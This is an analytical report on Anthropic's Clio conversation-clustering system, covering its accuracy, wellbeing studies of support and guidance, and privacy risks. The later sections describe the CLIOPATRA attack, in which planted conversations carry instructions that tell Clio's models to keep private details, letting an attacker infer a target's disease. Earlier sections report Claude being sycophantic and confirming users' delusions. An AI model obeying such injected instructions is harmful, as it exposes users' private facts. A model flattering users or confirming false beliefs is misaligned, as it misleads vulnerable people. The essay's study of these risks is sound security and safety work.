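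Reviewers at Anthropic checked the individual stages on real conversations too. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

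To test privacy, the researchers ran the automated auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which they counted as private. After the first layer, about 1.5% of summaries scored that low. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4.

This is a good result, but the test was limited. The paper doesn't state how many cluster descriptions the 5,000 conversations produced. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size used in its cost estimates, there would be about 50, and finding no failures in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. The result also depends on the auditor, which correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions. But the researchers had made the failing descriptions by adding invented private details to clean text, and an inserted name or address may be easier to spot than a combination of harmless facts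 like those that point to Marta. *Urania* (2025), which pursues a mathematical guarantee against such cases, also points out that Clio offers none.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Reading the conversations cost $45.00, describing the clusters cost $3.75, and building the hierarchy cost $0.06. The estimate appears to cover a single facet, so a study with a dozen questions would cost considerably more.

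### The limits Anthropic published in August 2026

Anthropic later gave three outside research groups access to Clio's results. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives them guidance on interpreting the clusters. The most important warning for wellbeing research is that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to facets about a conversation's topic. The original paper did not validate facets about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and Anthropic asks people not to cite the paper's figures in support of them.

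The 2024 Clio paper tested how well Claude rates conversations for safety concerns, which is the closest it came to testing whether Claude can identify lonely users. Claude's ratings of 200 conversations closely followed those of human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But a user can be desperately lonely in a conversation that raises no safety concern, so this result gives little reason to trust a cluster called "lonely users".

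If a facet's question requires an answer, Claude will give one even when the conversation offers no basis for it. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Questions that presume a problem do more damage, because they lead Clio to sort ordinary conversations into clusters that describe harms.

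Cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. One cause is the prompt for naming categories, in which those that clearly describe harmful behaviour "are slightly preferred". Another is Claude's tendency to name some issue, however minor. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Marta's cluster could easily be named "Give uncredentialed legal advice to distressed users", even if only a few people in it mentioned distress. This bias helps a safety team that wants to miss as little as possible, but it misleads anyone who reads the name as a description of the typical user.

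Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster for each open-ended facet. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. When grouping by topic, Clio might put Marta's conversation under divorce, and it would then not count toward the size of a cluster about loneliness.

The clusters also change from run to run, even on the same data. Claude may word a summary differently the second time, which can move it into a different cluster. If a sample contained 1,000 conversations about divorce, one run might put them all in one cluster, while another might put 400 of them in a cluster about legal letters. Someone comparing the two runs could wrongly conclude that conversations about divorce had fallen by 40%. A cluster can also combine unrelated activities, because Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to release.

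This is why Anthropic advises researchers to measure prevalence with classifiers and use clusters for qualitative insight. A classifier applies the same criteria to every conversation, regardless of what else is in the sample. It can also label Marta's conversation as being about both divorce and loneliness. Researchers can estimate classifiers' error rates and correct for them, but they have no similar correction for cluster boundaries that shift with the sample.

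Clustering is useful after a classifier has counted the conversations in a category, because it shows how they differ. If a classifier flags 2,000 conversations for loneliness, clustering them might reveal one group of people who have just moved, another of people caring for a sick parent, and a third of novelists writing dialogue. The first two groups would show a developer who needs help, and the third would show that the classifier mistakes fiction for users' own loneliness.

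### Repairing a badly worded question

An analyst who wants to know whether Claude is bad for lonely people might write the facet "How does this conversation harm the user's emotional wellbeing?" Clio also lets her supply the first words of every answer, which could be "The conversation harms the user by".

The model has to name a harm even for one of Marta's soup recipes from March, so it might answer that Claude encouraged her to eat alone. A few thousand such answers could form an alarming cluster about assistants replacing shared meals. A more serious problem is that the question is about an effect, which a conversation can't show.

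Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit way to answer that there is nothing to report, or filtering the conversations with a separate classifier first. The analyst could do both by splitting her question into three:

1. A screening question for every conversation: "Does the user describe their own feelings, sleep or contact with other people? Answer no for fiction or text about someone else."
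2. A classifier for those that pass: "Does the user say that they are lonely or have nobody to talk to? Answer yes, no or unclear."
3. An open-ended facet for those labelled yes: "What circumstances does the user connect with being alone? If they mention none, answer 'None stated'."

The first step now filters out the soup recipe. Marta's conversation about the divorce passes that step, gets a yes on the second question, and produces an answer about a separation on the third. The analyst would count the yes answers to the second question and cluster the answers to the third.

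She should also delete the opening words supplied for the model's answer. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study friction between people and Claude, meaning misunderstandings, wrong answers and other setbacks. They used a screening question to remove conversations without friction and let the model answer "No friction detected". But they also started its answer with "The friction occurs when", which makes it awkward to report that nothing went wrong. The screening question probably prevented most of the problems this could have caused.

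Shao and colleagues tested the question for each of their facets on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The model's first answers matched the researchers' own only 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until every answer agreed. Ten correct answers out of ten would normally be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and these ten are weaker evidence than that because the researchers had adjusted the wording to fit them. They couldn't repeat the check on Claude conversations because they didn't have permission to read them.

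A question that works on one set of conversations can fail on another. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic does, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that some questions that did well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one facet from the results it gave to a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had made the descriptions misleading.

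The analyst should therefore test her questions on many dull conversations as well as the emotional ones she cares about. Dull conversations are so common that, even with a low error rate, the ones counted by mistake could outnumber the emotional ones.

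## What grouped summaries have shown about support, advice and decisions

Since 2025, Anthropic and several outside groups have used Clio to study how people use Claude for comfort, advice and help with decisions. Most of their percentages come from classifiers run inside Clio rather than from cluster sizes.

### How often people seek support or guidance

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) estimates how often people talk to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. It calls these conversations "affective", a category that includes counselling, coaching, relationship advice, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. The researchers started with 4,459,238 random conversations from April 2025, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). One classifier removed requests to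 produce content, such as blog posts and stories, and another kept the affective conversations. The researchers also dropped roleplay in which the user sent fewer than four messages. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

Three people checked the classifiers on 100 conversations that users had chosen to send to Anthropic, and Claude agreed with them on the type of conversation 84% of the time. But these users may not be typical, and the category is so rare that if the classifiers wrongly accepted one in 100 ordinary conversations, mistakes would make up about a third of the 2.9%.

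The definition also leaves out some distress. In a separate check, 14% of the conversations that Claude judged emotionally significant fit none of the affective categories. Many of these were requests for medical information, which the researchers had deliberately excluded. But someone asking about her mother's chemotherapy may be more upset than someone who wants coaching.

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covered a broader kind of conversation, in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. It started with a sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Personal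 guidance includes practical questions about money and law, so the rise from 2.9% in the earlier study to 6% does not show that people were using Claude more emotionally.

Filtering for unique users stops heavy users from dominating the results. But the share of people who ever ask Claude for guidance is probably well above 6%, since most people's other conversations never reached the classifier. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* equates the 6% with "tens of thousands of people", which is the number in the sample and would be far larger among all Claude users.

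Shao and colleagues at Stanford studied how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to Claude, using 249,834 conversations from late April and early May 2026. Claude assessed how hard each task would be to undo, who would see the result and how much damage a mistake could do. It then classified 20% of the tasks as ephemeral, 24% as operational, 44% as consequential and 12% as high-stakes.

Anthropic (2026) reported that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. But this figure, 56%, leaves out the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate. As a share of all conversations, it is about 37%. Answers to a separate screening question support this correction. They put high-stakes tasks at 7.8% of all conversations, almost exactly 12% of the 66% that had a task to rate.

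"Delegating" also suggests that people gave up more control than the study found. Claude classified the person as leading and the AI as assisting in 72% of conversations. The consequential tier is broad enough to include a client email that needs careful wording.

The Stanford scale suits work better than private life. If Marta asked Claude to draft a reply to Pavel's solicitor, the task would probably rate as consequential or high-stakes. If she asked whether to resign, Claude might decide there was no task to rate, because the instructions exclude questions "with no deliverable". The study provides good evidence that people use Claude for work that affects others, but little evidence of how often they let it make decisions about their own lives.

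### Why a more positive ending is not better wellbeing

The June 2025 study also examined whether people sounded happier by the end of a conversation. The researchers had Claude rate the tone of the user's first three and last three messages in supportive conversations with at least six user messages. The scale ran from −1 for "very negative" to +1 for "very positive", so a move from "negative" to "neutral" counted as a gain of 0.5. On average, tone became slightly more positive in coaching, counselling, companionship and relationship advice, though the most common result was no change.

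Trade press reported this as a finding about users' feelings. Ticong (2025), in *Emotional AI?*, reported that users often leave "feeling emotionally lighter", under a headline saying that Claude makes them feel better. Anthropic had written that it measured only the language people used and could not claim lasting emotional benefits.

The ratings measure tone, which can differ greatly from wellbeing. The instructions require the model to ignore the subject entirely and to rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. The ratings could therefore show an improvement for someone who began a conversation in tears and ended it calmly resolved to die.

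Tone may also improve during a conversation because people state a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. A user might begin with "I can't face another letter from his solicitor", finish with "OK, thanks, that's clearer", and still lie awake until four in the morning. The researchers could have tested this explanation by applying the same measure to conversations about broken printers. If tone improved just as much there, the shift would not show anything specific to emotional support. Requiring at least six messages may also have excluded people whom Claude upset so much that they left early.

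Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring". Large swings in either direction were rare, which is some evidence that supportive conversations do not commonly become darker as they go on. It is much weaker evidence about dependence, because the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Each of Marta's nightly conversations in May could end warmly while she phoned her sister less and less. The researchers also left delusions and extreme use for later work.

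A group at Oxford has since used Clio to study how people feel while using Claude, with its own sample of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that users were more positive when Claude was warm, became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The relationships among states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. Anthropic still listed the Oxford write-up as unfinished in early December 2026.

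These early results do not show that Claude's warmth makes people happier. Cheerful users may draw warmer replies, and cheerfulness and warmth may both be more common in easy conversations. The link between refusals and pushback is unsurprising, since a refusal gives people something to object to. The results also depend on Claude's judgements of emotion, and the original Clio tests did not check how accurate those judgements are.

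### When Claude agrees too readily

Transcripts are better evidence of what the assistant did than of how the user felt. In the 2025 study, Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. That figure alone could mean that Claude was tactful or that it would agree with anything. The 2026 guidance study therefore measured sycophancy, or agreeing with or praising people more than the facts justify, such as telling a user that her partner is "definitely gaslighting" her after hearing only her side.

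A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships accounted for the most cases, about 1,100 by a rough calculation from the published percentages, or a third of the total.

Anthropic suggests that pressure from users contributes to sycophancy, which appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. But one of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, so Claude had an extra way to be rated sycophantic in conversations with pushback. This could account for some of the difference.

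Anthropic used the patterns to write artificial relationship conversations and trained newer models on them. It then tested those models on the openings of real conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Grouped results were still useful in practice because developers could use them to find where a behaviour was common and then test a change directly.

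The study's transcripts could not show how Claude's advice affected people or whether it changed their minds. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned looking for help elsewhere, such as from friends or professionals. Others said they had turned to Claude because they could not get or afford a professional. For them, bad advice from Claude might replace good advice from a lawyer or no advice at all, and the harm would differ in each case.

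### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the more serious risk that talking to an assistant could leave people with less control over their own lives. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her own values. A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have such an effect.

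They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table summarises the top two levels.

| What could be distorted | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude supports a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
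| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

Severe potential to distort users' beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. Severe potential to distort their judgements or their actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

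The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health and wellness or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of the sample.

The clusters illustrate these ratings. In one, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In another, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude supplied the wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Sharma and colleagues also estimated how common each pattern was by having Claude label the cluster descriptions and adding up the cluster sizes. They found, for instance, that Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with users and seldom by inventing facts. These estimates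 are less reliable than the severity ratings, because Anthropic later advised against using clusters to measure prevalence.

Over 95% of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The test is therefore little evidence that Claude can reliably tell moderate cases from severe ones, and the headline figure depends heavily on that distinction. The clusters on distorted beliefs drew on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, more than six times the number rated severe.

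Some of Claude's mistakes were easy to spot. It was supposed to flag users who treated it as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations was users requiring Claude to call them "Master".

Sharma and colleagues also found more disempowerment potential among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. This is plausible, but the same model rated both disempowerment potential and these user traits from the same text, and the definitions overlap. A message such as "I only trust your ethical guidance" could easily raise both the authority rating and the value-judgement rating.

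### Inferring what people did next

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of "actualized" disempowerment, where the potential had become real. In conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, Claude checked for statements that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, or had followed Claude's advice and regretted it. It found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270). It found no actualized distortion of value judgements.

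Suppose Marta sends her sister an angry message that Claude drafted. The method can count her if she returns to the same chat and writes "it wasn't me, I should have listened to my own intuition", but not if she expresses regret only in a new chat or to a friend, or never regrets the message. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures are probably a lower bound.

The figures could also be too high. Based on the number of conversations used to form the clusters, Claude seems to have checked about 13,000 for distorted actions. If it wrongly found regret in 1% of them, those errors would account for about half of the 270 cases. A user might also regret a message because it went badly, even though it expressed what she felt. False beliefs are even harder to judge. Most of the people in these conversations showed no regret, so Claude had to decide from the chat alone that their beliefs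 were false, even though some claims of this kind, such as being followed by a former partner, are true.

### The trend and the thumbs-up ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead studied the trend in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

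Personal subjects became more common in this sample, but the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time of the increase, though the rate kept rising for months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The people giving ratings may also have changed. As models improved, fewer people may have rated conversations because of broken code. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations had disempowerment potential, and half of the other 95 were no longer rated. The share would rise to 9.5% even if Claude and its users behaved as before. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude became more disempowering, though it is a good reason to keep measuring.

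Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, judgements or actions. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs also rated above average, which suggests that people did not notice the problem. Ratings were well below average where judgements or actions had gone wrong, but this is partly circular because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret.

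Developers can use these ratings to train models, which could end up rewarding answers that please people but mislead them. The researchers tested for this using 360 artificial prompts and one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make disempowering responses much more or less common.

### Low rates and large numbers

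Anthropic describes affective conversations as "relatively rare", and Sharma and colleagues call their rates of severe potential "relatively low". But Sharma and colleagues also note that low rates can still mean many conversations. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The daily total is an assumption, and other assistants may behave differently from Claude, but even a rate several times lower would leave thousands of such conversations every day.

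Both readings are correct. The low rate is useful to someone who wants to know whether a typical conversation is safe, while the large number is more useful to a company deciding how much to spend on prevention. An overall average can mislead the company, because so many conversations are about software. If coding conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall by roughly a quarter, but no lonely user would be better off.

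A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are involved. If every conversation carried the same 0.076% risk, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk is probably far more concentrated, so that fewer people have such conversations but some have them repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they can't tell how many people had the 76,000 conversations.

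Nor does potential harm mean that anyone came to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient, which creates potential for disempowerment even when the doctor acts well. If Marta let Claude make every decision about her divorce, her conversations could count as severe even if she got a fair settlement and was glad of the help. Leaving aside people who appear more than once, the number harmed would be:

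conversations with potential × share in which the user acts on it × share of those users who end up worse off than they otherwise would have been

Clio can estimate the number of conversations, but not the share of users who act on the advice or the share of those who end up worse off. With 76,000 conversations a day, about 1,500 people a day would be harmed if those shares were 10% and 20%, but only 38 if they were 1% and 5%. These percentages are invented, and nothing in the transcripts rules out either pair. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance, which could help estimate how many act on it. Estimating how many end up worse off would also require a comparison with similar people who did not get the advice.

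## Can private facts leak from grouped summaries?

Anthropic can safely publish cluster descriptions only if nobody can use them to learn private facts about a user. Tamkin and colleagues found no private details in the final descriptions when they tested Clio in 2024. But they used ordinary conversations and did not test whether someone could cause a leak on purpose.

### Why four layers do not make a guarantee

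A formal privacy guarantee limits how much any one conversation can change what a developer publishes, whatever the other conversations contain and whatever the reader already knows. Clio has no such guarantee. Two of its four layers tell a model to leave out private details, and a third asks a model to spot any that remain. Models usually follow such instructions, but they aren't guaranteed to.

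The other layer, the minimum group size, requires enough conversations and accounts but doesn't ensure that they belong to unrelated people. Marta is well hidden in a cluster with 99 strangers, but if one person wrote the other 99 conversations, he would recognise his own material in the description and could conclude that the rest came from her. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Research highlight* that experts have known about this weakness in size limits for decades and that the original Clio paper overlooked it.

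Several imperfect layers can give strong protection if they fail independently. If each of Clio's four layers failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together only once in 10,000. But they may well fail together, because a model that doesn't treat an illness as private when it summarises a conversation may not treat it as private when it audits the cluster. An attacker can also look for inputs that defeat every layer at once.

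### Accidental leaks of exact text

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often cluster descriptions repeat identifying text. The test used 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics, with 1,835 planted "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers. When software described each cluster by quoting examples from it, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries leaked at least one, although only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (about 3%) leaked.

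Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran a filter that deleted anything resembling an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries leaked from the 32 remaining clusters. The filter probably prevented most of the leaks, because those clusters still contained 1,699 canaries. But the test favoured the filter, since Mehta had set it up to recognise canaries. It would miss a sentence about a nurse who moved to Inverness in March, which matches none of its patterns.

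Clio doesn't quote conversations, so the 50 out of 52 result is weak evidence of Clio's leak rate. It is a better argument against adding sample quotations to make a wellbeing report more vivid.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

For *CLIOPATRA*, researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google attacked a local copy of Clio. They ran it on 1,000 conversations from WildChat and added 100 artificial medical conversations as targets. Each target conversation mentioned a patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to work out which of 47 diseases was in the patient's history.

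The attacker uses ordinary accounts, without breaking into the system, to add conversations that resemble the target's, hoping that Clio will group them with the target's. His conversations also contain instructions telling Clio's models to keep details that they should leave out. He then searches the cluster descriptions for the one that fits his target.

The attacker would get some answers right by luck. To measure how many, the researchers had a language model guess each disease from the same known facts without seeing any clusters, and it was right 22% of the time. The table compares the attack across four families of models that could run Clio. In the two middle columns, the attacker always answers, guessing when he finds nothing. In the last two, he searches by simple matching and answers only when he finds a disease in a matching description.

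| Models running Clio | Correct, simple matching | Correct, language model reads the clusters | Answers given when he may abstain | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The "up to 65%" in the paper's conclusion is the share of Qwen targets for which the attacker gave an answer. The comparable figure for Claude, the model family Anthropic designed Clio for, is 17%.

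The leak is easiest to measure with an attacker that abstains instead of guessing. With Claude, simple matching produced 34 correct answers out of 100, but 17 of these were guesses. The comparison with the 22% baseline also depends on how good the guesser is. With worked examples, the guesser reached 36% without seeing any clusters, more than the original matching attack achieved against Claude. Better guessing cannot explain the other 17 answers, which were all correct. But 17 correct answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of up to 16%, so an attacker could be confident but not certain.

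Much of the leak began in Claude's summaries of the individual target conversations, before the attacker did anything. These summaries included the disease 49% of the time and the patient's gender 53% of the time. The instruction to leave out identifying information lists things such as addresses and phone numbers, so a summary that mentions "a patient with a history of lung cancer" could reasonably be seen as following it. In a separate test, the researchers tried to extract secret software passwords from 100 conversations and recovered 56. The first layer had removed the other 44, so the later layers stopped none of the passwords that reached them. However, the users in these invented conversations had asked for the password to appear unchanged, which made it harder for the first layer to remove.

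### How the size of the study changes the risk

The attack worked much less often when Clio processed more conversations, because the planted ones were less likely to be grouped with the target's. In tests with Claude, an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one could extract the disease from 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure presumably represents two people out of 100, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%.

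Anthropic's studies usually start with far more than 100,000 conversations, but wellbeing researchers often filter them before clustering. Sharma and colleagues formed their distorted-belief clusters from about 7,200 conversations, and a study of loneliness might use 2,000. The paper on the attack describes Clio as inherently unsafe for runs of 1,000 or 10,000. Its figures may not apply exactly to wellbeing studies, because WildChat covers many subjects. In a set of only lonely people, a target would have more neighbours with similar stories, which could make her harder to isolate. Nobody has published a test of this, so a team that filters heavily before clustering should not rely on the 2% figure.

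The artificial targets were also unusually easy to attack. The researchers required each one to state the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, but Marta might spread these details over weeks of conversations. The attacker knew the minimum group size, and the data always included both the attacker's conversations and the target's. In a real study, Anthropic would draw a random sample, which might include neither.

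### What the automated auditor missed

Clio's last layer, an auditor that scores cluster descriptions for privacy, is meant to catch leaks that get past the other layers. Clio removes descriptions that score 1 or 2. The researchers left the auditor out of the main experiment and tested it separately on 163 clusters from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. The auditor gave none of them a 1 or 2, even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring, and it gave more than half of them a perfect 5.

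The auditor's stated reasons for its high scores were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that many people share the same age, gender or illness. Each detail by itself does fit many people, but the auditor's only input is the description, so its scores can't account for what a reader already knows. Its 98% accuracy in the 2024 tests is compatible with this, since those tests used private details that Tamkin and colleagues had inserted.

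Human reviewers might notice a cluster that described one oddly specific patient, so the researchers built a second version of the attack that disguised the leaked disease as part of an unrelated request. With Claude, this version succeeded almost as often as the first, and only about 15% of the resulting descriptions mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms. Checking for those details is weaker evidence that the attack would go unnoticed than showing the descriptions to reviewers who know what kind of attack to expect.

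Other companies' systems may have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users. The researchers think this design makes it much harder to extract free text, but they say an attacker could still plant conversations to push a small group past the minimum. They make related criticisms of systems at Microsoft and Google, but they did not test attacks on any of the three systems.

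### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing clusters from its outside research programme in August 2026, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. Anthropic gave the lab the clusters, a document describing the attacks it wanted them to withstand, two weeks, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. The lab could not identify anyone or find any other breach of the standard Anthropic had set.

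The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Many unrelated people had used the software, and the cluster description repeated some of its distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy breach, because the lab could not connect the project to any particular user or organisation. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and test future releases itself using the lab's method.

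The lab was a strong choice of attacker. According to the AI Security and Privacy Lab (2025), its members had previously found weaknesses in Diffix, a commercial system for anonymising databases, and in Apple's method for collecting data from phones. They had also shown that Google's privacy guarantees for some Maps data were incorrect. One of the *CLIOPATRA* researchers had worked with them on the Apple attack. The $1,000 budget was also reasonable. Lermen and colleagues' agents cost $1 to $4 per attempt to identify a forum user, so that budget would have paid for at least 250 such attempts.

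The audit is good evidence that a skilled outsider would struggle to identify people from these particular clusters. It provides almost no evidence about planted conversations, because Anthropic had collected the conversations and formed the clusters before the lab began. Anthropic's staff had also reviewed every cluster by hand. The *CLIOPATRA* researchers could check every answer because they had written the target conversations. A red team working with real clusters can't check its guesses this way, so the lab might not have been able to tell a correct guess about a real user from a wrong one.

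### What Anthropic's threat model covers

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they know and can do, and what counts as success. Under Anthropic's threat model, a breach occurs when someone links a named person to their use of Claude, or learns a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. Narrowing a cluster down to a small group can be enough. Anthropic gives the example of 20 real people, whose identification would matter much more if they had asked about ending a relationship than if they liked swimming.

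Anthropic assumes that an attacker would be a competent and determined outsider, an idea it takes from British guidance on anonymisation. This person knows how Clio works, has the best available AI models, and can use anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives and social media. The only material they have from Anthropic is what it publishes.

This description fits a journalist or a stranger better than someone close to the user. Pavel knows private details, such as when he and Marta separated, what his solicitor wrote and how badly she was sleeping. In *CLIOPATRA*, the attacker may have learned a symptom in person or from a mutual friend. This difference matters for wellbeing research because the people with the strongest reasons to find out what someone told an assistant are often partners, relatives and employers.

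Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants conversations. It accepts that such an attack is possible but judges the risk too small to be serious, because it considers the difficulty "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a group that met the minimum size, and pass both automated and human review.

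### Where the two sides disagree

The October 2026 version of *CLIOPATRA* replies that opening Clio's results to outsiders creates new motives for an attack. An earlier version had noted that when only employees could see the clusters, an attacker would need an employee to read the results, but publication removes that obstacle. Desfontaines had suggested that Clio might be safe enough in practice partly because Anthropic was not sharing its data publicly. That reason no longer applies to the August clusters.

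The researchers cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as evidence that people can plant conversations in bulk. It describes a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who were copying Claude's abilities to train other models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. This shows that a large organisation can add a huge number of conversations to Claude's traffic, but these operators were after something far more valuable than one person's medical history. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have since cut the data harvested in such campaigns by around 90% to 99%. Those methods might not stop someone from planting conversations, since the planter only needs Anthropic to record them and doesn't need Claude's answers.

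Anthropic's strongest argument against the risk of this attack is that it samples conversations at random. An attacker can plant more conversations to make up for those the sample leaves out, but he cannot make Anthropic pick his target's. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000 (an invented rate) and the attack works on 1% of the targets included. The chance of exposing one particular conversation would be one in 100,000. This makes the attack a poor way to spy on one particular person. It would work better for someone with a long list of possible victims, because he could wait for any of them to turn up and make no guess about the rest. The researchers have not tested an attack on many people at once.

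Anthropic's argument that secrecy prevents attacks is weaker. If it runs studies regularly, outsiders may be able to predict the dates, and an attacker could plant conversations continuously without knowing them. Many studies will also be about what users want, so the attacker may not need to know the exact question. Anthropic treats a dishonest researcher and someone who plants conversations as separate threats, but the two could work together. The researcher would know the question, and the trial run on WildChat that Anthropic uses to catch suspicious study designs would not include the planted conversations.

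Anthropic and *CLIOPATRA* also seem to consider different attacks. Anthropic describes an attacker who plants conversations to push a target into a cluster small enough to reveal something about them, and concludes that the attacker would at best change a few abstract labels. In *CLIOPATRA*, the planted conversations also give instructions to the models that write the descriptions, and the attacker stands to learn which disease the target has.

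Anthropic and the *CLIOPATRA* researchers agree that Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and that it would be a breach if an outsider learned an identifiable person's illness. They disagree about whether anyone would make the effort to attack Clio, and about what a privacy claim should rest on. Anthropic relies on the whole process, including sampling, undisclosed dates and human review. *CLIOPATRA* argues that the system's design should protect people even if an attacker gets past those obstacles, and that formal methods such as Urania are more promising, despite the loss of detail.

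An experiment on the real system could settle much of the practical dispute. Anthropic could recruit volunteers to hold conversations that mention invented illnesses. An outside team could try to discover those illnesses by planting its own conversations, without knowing the dates or the question. If the sample were too small to include enough volunteers, Anthropic could deliberately add some and adjust for how rarely ordinary sampling would have picked them. The team would submit its answers before seeing the list of illnesses, so both sides could count how many it had identified correctly.

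## Differential privacy for counts and trends

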